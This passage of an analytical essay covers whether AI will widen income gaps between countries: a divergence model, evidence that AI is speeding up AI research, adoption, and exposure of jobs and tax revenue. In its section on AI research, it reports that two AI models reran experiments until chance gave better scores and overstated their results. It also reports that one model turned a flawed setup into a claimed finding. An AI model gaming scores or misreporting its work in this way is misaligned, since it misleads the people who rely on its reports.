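Now suppose that hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly. The leader learns only from the AI it can actually run, so a technology gap has to work through income and hardware before it feeds back. Holding the technology gap at 1 again, higher income adds 0.05 a year to the hardware gap directly. The hardware gap also raises income, which offsets part of its own decay and leaves a net decay of 0.10. It settles at 0.5. Learning by doing then adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10 a year, to the technology gap, less than the 0.15 that copying removes. The general condition for the gaps to widen, again with a negative $\lambda_x$, is

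$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

Here that is 0.010 against 0.015, so the gap closes. The stable gap is stable only because hardware is scarce.

The gap also closes very slowly. Solving the equations shows that its lasting component shrinks by about 2 percent a year, taking over 30 years to halve, which explains why the gap looks almost constant over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. The gap would widen, even with scarce chips, if the leader put slightly more of its income into hardware, so that $\mu$ rose from 0.05 to above 0.064.

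The other worlds give clearer results:

| Imagined world | Plentiful hardware: $\beta\rho$ against $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ | Scarce hardware: $\beta\mu$ against $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Closes either way |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.010 against 0.015 | Closes only if hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Widens either way |
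| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Widens either way |

In the "scaling wall" scenario, AI stops improving much and rivals catch up quickly. In the "development flywheel", rivals copy even faster than in the "stable gap", but learning by doing is so strong that the leader still pulls further ahead. In the "intelligence explosion", $\lambda_x$ is 0.1. A positive value means that better AI helps to build still better AI, so the gap would widen even without learning by doing.

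When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the effect on income, but the follower's technology gap keeps widening at the same rate. With scarce hardware the condition is more complicated, though slow investment still mainly affects timing.

### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges in the first table, half with fast investment and half with slow. Between 20 and 24 percent of the runs converged, depending on the investment regime and the length of the head start. Between 39 and 62 percent produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening but usually still small, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer at the end.

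At a hundredfold gap, a leader that spends 10 percent of its income on AI hardware spends as much on it in one year as the follower produces in ten. Longer head starts made such gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent. In this model, then, the feedback determines whether a runaway occurs, and the length of the lead mostly determines how severe it is.

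These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters. He drew $\lambda_x$ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 percent of the runs. A positive $\lambda_x$ means that the technology gap reinforces itself, which guarantees divergence in this model. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive $\lambda_x$. Of the other 82, 80 depended on reinvesting income in hardware, and only two on the loop between use and improvement alone.

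Roughly 78 percent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the runs without it. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that technology gaps reinforce themselves should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent under the model, and someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance should put it at about 42 percent. Disagreement about the outcome comes almost entirely from disagreement about $\lambda_x$.

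Even the 78 percent figure depends on how strong the reinforcement is. The average positive value in the simulations is 0.25, enough on its own to double the technology gap in under three years. Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.5 from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. He uses a fourfold speed-up, which adds three times the current rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after others copy it. This gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53.

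This step seems flawed because the calculation gives how many units the technology gap would grow by each year, whereas $\lambda_x$ is a rate that the model multiplies by the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. With a $\lambda_x$ of 0.5, the gap grows more slowly than the calculation implies at the start of a race, when it is small, and much faster later.

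### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma also tested two packages of measures the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar barriers to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

Where technology reinforces itself, late denial or containment rarely prevents a hundredfold gap. The strongest denial package prevents it in 11.5 percent of cases and the strongest containment package in under 1 percent. If the follower starts earlier, denial still succeeds only about a quarter of the time. Where technology doesn't reinforce itself, medium denial prevents the hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of cases and strong denial in 92.8 percent, even starting from a fivefold gap. Containment prevents it in 10 to 19 percent. These last figures come from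 only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That holds for self-reinforcing technology, but his other results don't really support it. Without self-reinforcement, strengthening a late response from weak to strong raises its success rate from 30 to 93 percent, and the success of strong denial varies little with timing early in the race. A follower that doesn't know whether the technology is self-reinforcing still has a good reason to act early, because waiting does the most harm if it is.

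A follower may not be able to carry out the more effective package, because at present only the leader can withhold advanced chips. The follower could more realistically build more hardware of its own or rent it abroad, but the model doesn't test that policy directly.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

The economic model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, which it is not yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models, including two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

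In an appendix, Sytsma treats AI and people as imperfect substitutes, and the effect depends on how much AI an economy already uses. Suppose the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other, is 2. Where AI does ten times as much work as people, 1 percent more AI raises total effective labour by 0.76 percent, compared with 0.91 percent under perfect substitution. Where AI does a tenth as much work as people, the same increase adds 0.24 percent instead of 0.09 percent. Imperfect substitution might therefore make the income gap open sooner but widen more slowly later. The appendix doesn't cover an elasticity below 1, where production needs both AI and people. Human labour would then cap what deployment can add, and an endlessly widening income gap would have to come from technology or capital.

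The equations are also linear, and they express gaps as logarithms. If a log gap doubles from 1 to 2 and again to 4, the leader goes from 2.7 times as rich as the follower to 7.4 times and then 55 times. Nothing in the model slows this down. In reality, a follower has more to copy when it is further behind, and Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up grew stronger with the gap, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit. For a hundredfold gap to open in 20 years, the leader would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points every year, which leaves plenty of time for stronger catch-up to slow the divergence.

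The model also leaves out trade, which matters even more because Davidson's doubts rest on it. Neither economy in the model buys the other's AI. In practice, a German manufacturer can use American AI and share in the resulting income even if Germany has no frontier AI company. But trade may also help the leader. An American company that sells to the manufacturer can learn from how it uses the system, so the leader would benefit from learning by doing in both economies. How fast firms in either country adopt the technology is a separate constraint.

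Finally, Sytsma's model assumes that AI is reliable, does what its operators intend and stays under their control. In the model, a leader that deploys AI recklessly therefore only gains, whereas in reality accidents and misuse could erase much of its advantage, as Jackson argues.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Because so much depends on $\lambda_x$, it matters whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data.

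METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

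They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

The report changed some forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project analysis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had hardly changed their forecasts. Now all the forecasters think that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI.

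The forecasters' dates depend a good deal on the method. Simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's own model gives a median of February 2027, but only after the forecasters discard every run that doesn't match the acceleration of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given an acceleration that large less than a 4 percent chance by November 2026, so the February date rests on a small and unusual set of runs.

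Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings similarly. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. She also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra and the AI Futures Project both rely mainly on the METR report, so if METR has misread Anthropic's data, their conclusions are wrong too.

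AI has done less well in direct tests of whether it can invent research methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment that Epoch AI ran in October. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training a model. It compared their techniques with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

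Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. Their test uses a single human paper, so it can't show how AI would do across the field. They also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

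The two sets of findings are compatible. Much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and improving well-defined scores, and AI can speed all of that up without having original ideas. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, though researchers also had more computing power. As AI takes over the easier work, the tasks it can't do take up more of the researchers' time, and compute may become scarcer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that collecting data from real-world experiments could also become a limit. Doubling the speed of research may therefore not lead directly to another doubling.

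None of this measures $\lambda_x$, which concerns the gap between countries. If American and Chinese laboratories both work 1.7 times as fast, neither gains a growing lead from the speed-up. If only the American ones do, putting 1.7 into Sytsma's calculation gives 0.7 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.12. That is well below 0.25, the average of the positive values in his simulations, and it has the same problem with units as his upper limit.

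Open-weight models trailed the frontier by 8 months in most of 2025 and 5.5 months in mid-2026, taking the midpoints of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges. If the frontier is now moving 1.4 times as fast, METR's figure for all developers, 5.5 months today bring as much progress as 7.7 months did before, so the capability gap has barely narrowed. A gap that doubled every three years would have grown by about a quarter in a year. These figures show no such growth, though they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller increase. They also predate most of the acceleration at Anthropic. For May 2026, Lifland and colleagues use an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2 times.

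## Adoption: how capability becomes national output

A better AI model adds nothing to a country's output until people there use it. Adoption, the spread of AI into firms, laboratories and public bodies, is separate from invention, and a country can be good at only one of them. Some scholars think adoption matters more, in which case the countries that build frontier AI may not gain the most from it.

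### Dyes, machine tools and how America overtook Britain

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the technologies that matter most to a country's rise are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which keep improving and find uses in nearly every sector. In his account, their gains arrive decades after the invention and go to the country that spreads them most widely. This contradicts a popular view that a country rises by dominating a new industry while it is young and collecting the profits. Ding argues that spreading a technology widely depends on "skill infrastructure", the colleges and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

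One of his cases covers the decades before the First World War. Germany led the most science-based industry of the day, synthetic dyes. An English chemist, William Perkin, discovered the first commercially successful one in 1856, but by 1914 German companies made nearly nine-tenths of the world's supply. The United States had weaker science, but its gunmakers had developed machine tools that cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. The tools spread to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and colleges founded with federal land grants after 1862 trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Britain bought the tools too, in the 1850s for its rifle factory at Enfield, but they spread more slowly through British industry.

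Angus Maddison's historical estimates of output per head fit this account, though imperfectly. In 1870 Britain was about 30 percent ahead of the United States, and by 1913 it was 7 percent behind. Over that period output per head grew 1.8 percent a year in the United States and 1.0 percent in Britain, but it also grew 1.6 percent a year in Germany, which was strong in dyes and chemistry.

A stronger objection comes from the economic historian Stephen Broadberry (1998), who compared productivity sector by sector and found that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers off farms and becoming more productive in services. American manufacturing was already far more productive than Britain's in 1870, and its lead changed little afterwards. Machine tools mostly served manufacturing, so they can't directly explain why the United States overtook Britain, although offices and shops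 did buy typewriters and cash registers made with them. The case clearly shows that a country can invent a technology and lose the gains from it, as Britain did with dyes, but it is weaker evidence that engineering education decided which country came out ahead.

Ding applies his theory to AI and thinks the United States is better placed than China, because he expects computer scientists and AI specialists to spread more widely through the US economy. Under his theory, the country that invents a technology can therefore still come out ahead, but invention alone is not enough.

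### Why organisations change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four processes: inventing better AI methods, building products, individuals using those products, and reorganising work around them. Methods can improve in months, but reorganising work takes years or decades because people have to learn new jobs, managers have to redesign procedures, and regulators and insurers have to decide what they will accept.

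Electricity is the standard example. The first factories to adopt it replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, so they saved little. The large gains came when manufacturers put a small motor on every machine, which let them arrange the floor to suit the flow of work. This required new buildings and training, and it took about forty years from the first power stations.

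Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the gain from a general-purpose technology comes from using it across many sectors.
2. Using it well requires skilled people, usable data and reorganised work.
3. Each country has to build these for itself, and doing so takes years.
4. Other countries can get hold of the technology soon after its invention.
5. So the country that invents the technology need not gain the most from it.

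The history of computers supports the claim about many sectors. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), reviews studies which found that most of the productivity gains from computers came from the businesses that used them, such as distributors and banks. The computer industry was too small a part of the economy to contribute as much.

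There is reasonable evidence that skills help explain AI adoption, but their importance relative to other factors is uncertain. Bellon and colleagues compared AI adoption by businesses in about 30 countries and found that skills, digital infrastructure and openness to trade explain 76 percent of the differences. They rank skills first, but the order depends on the method. In the same regression, a country one standard deviation better on infrastructure has an adoption rate 7.3 percentage points higher, compared with 5.7 for skills. Skills and infrastructure both take a long time to build. Companies also have a reason to train too few people, since rivals can hire them away.

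The diffusion argument, that a country can gain from technology developed elsewhere by adopting it widely, is weakest on access. Once a British factory had bought an American lathe, the US government could not switch it off. A country that rents a frontier model can lose it if the supplier stops selling, so the argument holds only while supply continues. Open-weight models are closer to the lathe, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own hardware without the supplier's permission.

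### Which countries use AI most

Usage figures vary widely with what they count. Bellon and colleagues collect business surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI at all. In 2025, the US Census Bureau asked more narrowly whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and its survey includes many more very small firms. Microsoft uses data from devices running its software to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI products. Anthropic divides a country's share of total Claude use by the country's share of the working-age population, so 1 means average use.

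| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using any AI (Bellon and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | EU 37%, US 36%, UK 34% |
| Firms using AI in production in the past two weeks (US Census Bureau) | August 2025 | US just under 10% |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft) | Second half of 2025 | United Arab Emirates 64%, Singapore 61%, US 28% |
| Claude use relative to population (Anthropic) | August 2025 | Israel 7.0, Singapore 4.6, US 3.6 |

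The two American business figures cover the same summer but differ almost fourfold, so official figures from different countries can be meaningfully compared only if the surveys asked the same questions. All of these numbers are more than a year old, and current rates are probably higher everywhere. The British rate nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

Still, by all of these measures, the United States had the best models but not the most widespread use. Fifteen EU countries, led by Finland and Denmark, had a larger share of firms using AI than the United States did, though none of them builds a model that rivals the leading American ones.

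Breadth of use may be the wrong measure, though. In these surveys, a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with AI counts as much as a bank that runs thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The United States could lead in intensity of use without leading in the number of users. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and most of the world's frontier compute is American. If agents become a large part of the workforce, the country with the most compute will have a head start in adoption too. It would also benefit from the feedback central to Sytsma's model, in which using the technology improves it.

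The United States invented much of the technology behind computers and also used it better than Europe did. According to Bellon and colleagues, European investment in computing grew about as fast as American investment in the 1990s, but American firms started with more equipment and reorganised more effectively around it.

In January 2026 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which asks whether AI will cause a second divergence like the one that began with the Industrial Revolution. The paper compares countries on investment, AI performance and adoption, and finds clear leaders. It calls AI's future impact uncertain and concentrates on what can be measured now, but it also sets out the Trump administration's plan for American dominance.

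Adoption is the only one of those three measures that reveals much about output. Investment and performance mostly show who is building AI. The historical comparison is also a reason not to treat AI as a race with one winner. The first Great Divergence separated the countries that industrialised from those that didn't, and many of those that industrialised had invented few of the machines they used.

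### How much output the gains could add

Economists disagree about the size of the gains by a factor of more than 35. Bellon and colleagues report estimates from below 1 percent to 35 percent over a decade. These refer to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Most of the estimates come from multiplying a few numbers:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx s \times a \times c$$

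where $s$ is the share of tasks AI could do, $a$ is the share of those tasks for which firms actually adopt it, and $c$ is the average saving on each. Published estimates put $s$ anywhere from 23 to 80 percent, and experiments put the improvement per task at 15 to 55 percent. If firms adopted AI for every task it could do, the low ends would give a gain of about 3.5 percent and the high ends 44 percent.

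Adoption makes a large difference to the economic gain from AI. In a 2024 estimate that is among the lowest, the economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI could do about 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use for only 23 percent of those within ten years. With a saving of about 14 percent of total cost on each task, the gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14, or roughly 0.6 percent. If firms adopted AI wherever it could do the work, the same calculation would give nearly 3 percent.

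Bellon and colleagues' own model of the United Kingdom includes adoption explicitly. Firms use AI for a task once it costs less than the worker, and the cost of adoption falls steadily to a fifth of its starting level over 17 years. AI spreads twice as fast as earlier automation of routine work, and it saves 27 percent on each task. This produces the following gains over an economy without AI:

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
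|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.53% | 1.40% |
| Output | 3.26% | 7.96% |
| Extra output from clearer regulation | +1.24 points | +1.72 points |
| Extra output from more AI specialists | +0.83 points | +1.58 points |

Output rises more than productivity because cheaper automation leads firms to invest more. Some of that money goes to foreign AI providers, so the output figure may overstate what stays in Britain.

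An 8 percent gain over ten years is a little under 0.8 percent a year. At that pace, a country that adopts AI two years later than its rival loses about 1.5 percent of output, far less than the runaway gaps in the previous section. But the 27 percent saving comes from experiments published in 2023, which used much weaker AI than today's, and the model doesn't account for AI speeding up research. Both probably make the estimate too low.

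The results support the diffusion view up to a point. Britain builds no leading frontier model, yet its likely productivity gains match America's in the IMF work that Bellon and colleagues cite, at 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. Britain has high wages and a lot of finance and professional services, where AI saves the most. National policy also matters. According to the paper, clearer rules and more specialists could together raise the output gain by two thirds. Adding their separate effects gives 63 percent after five years but only 41 percent after ten, so the two-thirds figure seems to describe the first five years.

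In the same model, however, access to the best AI can be worth a lot. In one scenario, foreign AI becomes too expensive to use, and British firms switch to a domestic model that delivers 90 percent of the benefits on each task. The productivity gain after five years falls from 0.53 to 0.30 percent. Losing a tenth of the benefit per task reduces the total gain by more than two fifths because, on many tasks, the best model beats a worker only narrowly and a slightly worse one doesn't beat the worker at all. The effect should shrink as AI gets cheaper. Until then, a modest advantage in the best models could make a large difference to adoption.

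The premium probably varies across the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. They built their benchmark around the fields where they think the strongest models are worth the most, including chip design, biology, finance and cybersecurity, and left out government and real estate. If they are right, most of an economy can adopt AI well with second-best models. A country without frontier access would fall behind in a few sectors, but some of those supply tools and discoveries that other sectors depend on.

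### How much paid work AI can do

Factories had to be rebuilt around the electric motor, but a firm might be able to give an AI agent an employee's job and change nothing else, because the agent can in principle read the same documents and use the same software. If so, adoption could be much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects from fields such as design and data analysis and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

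That is extraordinarily fast progress, but freelance projects suit AI unusually well because the client has already decided what is needed, collected the files and written a brief. Inside a firm, this preparation is much of the work. A company that wants to hand 40 percent of its projects to an agent first has to reorganise its work into pieces defined this clearly.

Epoch AI's test, which uses tasks from its own work, is closer to an ordinary job. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

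In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count 65 percent as a failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who knows the subject has to catch such a mistake, and that may take longer than doing the work. Open-weight models struggled even with clearly defined tasks like coding, which matters for countries that plan to rely on them.

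No model passed the November round either, though two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. A country choosing AI for its businesses would learn little from the index alone about how useful each model would be.

These results suggest that adoption will come in jumps. A skilled person still has to check everything produced by a model that meets 82 percent of the requirements, until models reliably meet all of them. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and its staff now partly automate that work. As models become reliable at more tasks, fewer reviewers are needed, and countries with many skilled workers lose some of their advantage.

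Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest models close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, but points out that most jobs also involve many other tasks. Some limits are also deliberate. Bellon and colleagues assume that half of the regulatory constraint on AI should stay however good it gets, because a qualified person should remain responsible for decisions such as medical ones. Because of agents, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades may well be too pessimistic for office work that is easy to check, but adoption in hospitals and courts will probably take longer.

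### When adoption helps in a crisis

Whether adoption makes a country more resilient depends largely on what it does with the time AI saves. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims a day, and AI raises the number its staff can process from 100 to 130. A flood then closes its offices for ten days, leaving a backlog of 1,000 claims. With a backlog $B$, a daily capacity $C$ and a daily inflow $D$, the time needed to clear it is

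$$T = \frac{B}{C - D}$$

The insurer can clear 30 extra claims a day, so it catches up in about 33 days. Without AI, it would have no spare capacity and would never catch up.

Suppose the insurer had used AI to cut costs, reducing its staff until capacity was 105 claims a day. In ordinary times customers would notice no difference, and profits would be higher. But after the flood, clearing the backlog would take 200 days. If there were no flood but the AI failed, the full staff could still process 100 claims a day by hand and keep up. The reduced staff could process only about 81, so the backlog would grow by 19 claims a day until the AI was restored.

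Competition pushes private firms to keep fewer staff, because spare capacity costs money every day and an emergency such as a flood may never come. Public bodies under pressure to save money face much the same choice.

Bellon and colleagues estimate the value of resilience to losing foreign AI. If restrictions raised the cost of adopting foreign models by 25 percent, the output gain after five years would fall from 3.26 to 0.54 percent, a loss of about £82 billion a year. A domestic alternative would recover about £40 billion of that. The loss is this large because adoption costs fall slowly in the model. After five years the cost is 76 percent of its starting level, and a 25 percent markup raises it to 96 percent, its level in the first year. A 40 percent markup raises it above the starting level and eliminates the gain.

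Actual AI prices are falling far faster, by a factor of 13 a year according to Epoch AI, which would cancel a 25 percent markup in about a month. But much of the cost of adoption is staff and new procedures, which don't get cheaper that quickly, so the true loss from a markup is probably in between.

The calculation probably understates the damage from a sudden cutoff. In the model, firms facing restrictions adopt less AI, and the worst outcome is that Britain gains nothing from it. But firms that have already reorganised around AI can end up worse off than before they adopted it, like those in Country A, because the reorganisation that produces the largest gains is also the hardest to undo. A factory could have gone back to steam if it had only swapped its steam engine for one large motor, but not once it had been rebuilt with a motor on every machine.

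## Economic exposure: jobs, tax revenue and the investment boom

AI can reduce a country's income even if hardly anyone there uses it. If an American bank uses a chatbot to answer customer calls, call-centre workers in Manila may lose their jobs. Economic exposure is the share of a country's income, tax revenue or wealth that a single development in AI could remove. Resilience covers how well the country copes and recovers, as well as its exposure.

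Countries without frontier AI companies are at risk mainly if AI succeeds, because it could replace their workers while the profits go to other countries. Countries with frontier companies may lose jobs too, but they are also at risk if AI earns less than investors expect, because much of their recent investment and stock market wealth depends on AI.

### Where the wages and profits go

Suppose an insurer in a country with no frontier AI company replaces some of its claims staff with a foreign AI service. The staff lose their wages, so the government collects less income tax from them and, because they spend less, less sales tax. The insurer keeps the difference between the old wages and the price of the service, and pays tax on that profit at home. The rest of the wage money goes to the AI company, which books its profit in another country.

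Let $W$ be the displaced wage bill, $t_w$ the tax rate on wages (including tax on what workers buy), $t_p$ the tax rate on profits, and $f$ the share of the saved wages that goes abroad. If the displaced workers earn a share $q$ of their old wages in new jobs, the government's yearly loss is

$$\text{loss} = W\left[t_w(1-q) - t_p(1-f)\right]$$

Take a displaced wage bill of €10 billion, a tax rate of 30 percent on wages and one of 20 percent on profits.

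| Share of the money that goes abroad | Yearly loss if workers find no new jobs | Share of old wages they must recover for the government to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €1.0 billion | 33% |
| 60% | €2.2 billion | 73% |
| 100% | €3.0 billion | 100% |

If the government's total revenue is €50 billion a year, the middle case puts 4.4 percent of it at risk. The break-even column matters more in the long run, because most people who lose a job eventually find another. If they recover half their old wages, a country that keeps all the profits collects more tax than before, while one that sends 60 percent of the money abroad still collects less.

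The formula leaves out unemployment benefits, which would add to the cost. It also treats the insurer's savings as profit. If competition forces the insurer to cut prices instead, domestic customers have more to spend, and the government recovers some revenue through sales tax.

There is little evidence yet of the whole chain at work in any country. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes it in one of five scenarios, in which AI displaces workers widely and the profits largely go overseas. The office doesn't estimate how likely this is, and it deliberately leaves out any response by the British government. Even the first step is hard to see in the United States, which has better data than most countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effects on the labour market were small and mixed by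 mid-2026.

### Call centres

Call centres are a better place to look, because AI can already handle many calls and companies often buy the work from abroad. They are also the worst case for the tax base. When an American client replaces Filipino agents with AI, the client and its AI supplier keep all the money, as in the last row of the table.

Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls in the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall is the steepest. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled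 or fallen while other office work has kept growing. This divergence is the best reason to suspect AI, since a general slump would have hit the other office jobs too.

Philippine contact-centre and business-process firms kept growing in 2025, adding about 60,000 workers to reach 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. These figures and the decline that Revelio Labs measured can both be right. Rich countries may be moving work to the Philippines even as the industry shrinks overall, and the Philippine count includes office work unrelated to phone calls. The count also stops at the end of 2025, so it misses the latest and steepest part of the decline.

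AI might even help offshore workers by making language less of a barrier. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that an early translation tool on eBay increased international exports by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that call centres may now be seeing a similar effect.

Whether jobs survive depends on how much more work clients buy as it gets cheaper. In one study that Punongbayan cites, AI assistance let customer support staff resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, so an employer would need 15 percent more work to keep everyone busy. The head of the outsourcing company TaskUs expects AI agents to have a much larger effect, cutting the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If prices fell by as much, clients would have to buy 33 to 100 percent more support to keep their total spending the same, and some of that spending would go to AI suppliers.

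The wider Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes information technology, employs about 1.9 million people and has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this is partly a correction of an overambitious plan, since the old target required growth of 9.6 percent a year and the industry grew only 3.7 percent in 2025. Proposed American restrictions on offshoring could also be discouraging clients from expanding there. But if AI is the cause, the damage would probably first appear as jobs that firms never create, and a government that had counted on taxing those wages would be short of money even if no one were laid off.

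Workers who leave call centres often take a pay cut. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries only 10.8 percent of those who move get jobs in technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The Philippines therefore can't count on workers' new jobs to replace all the lost wages, as they would need to do to protect its tax revenue. The outsourcing industry's revenue of $40 billion equals roughly 8 percent of the country's GDP, so if the industry lost a tenth of its business to AI, the direct loss would be at most about 0.8 percent of GDP.

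### What the boom adds to the American economy

The United States is spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). Few investment booms have been as large. American railway investment was 2.4 percent of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890, and investment in telecoms and fibre was 0.8 percent between 1996 and 2003 (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*). The latest projection, in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, is that AI investment will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

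The data-centre boom has added little to American output so far. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but he assumes that 75 percent of it went on imports, which don't count towards American GDP. The rest is worth about 0.3 percent of GDP, which is also the model's estimate of the total effect. Rising share prices have made households richer and more willing to spend, and including that effect raises the estimate to 0.6 percent. The higher estimate still leaves out any gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are small so far.

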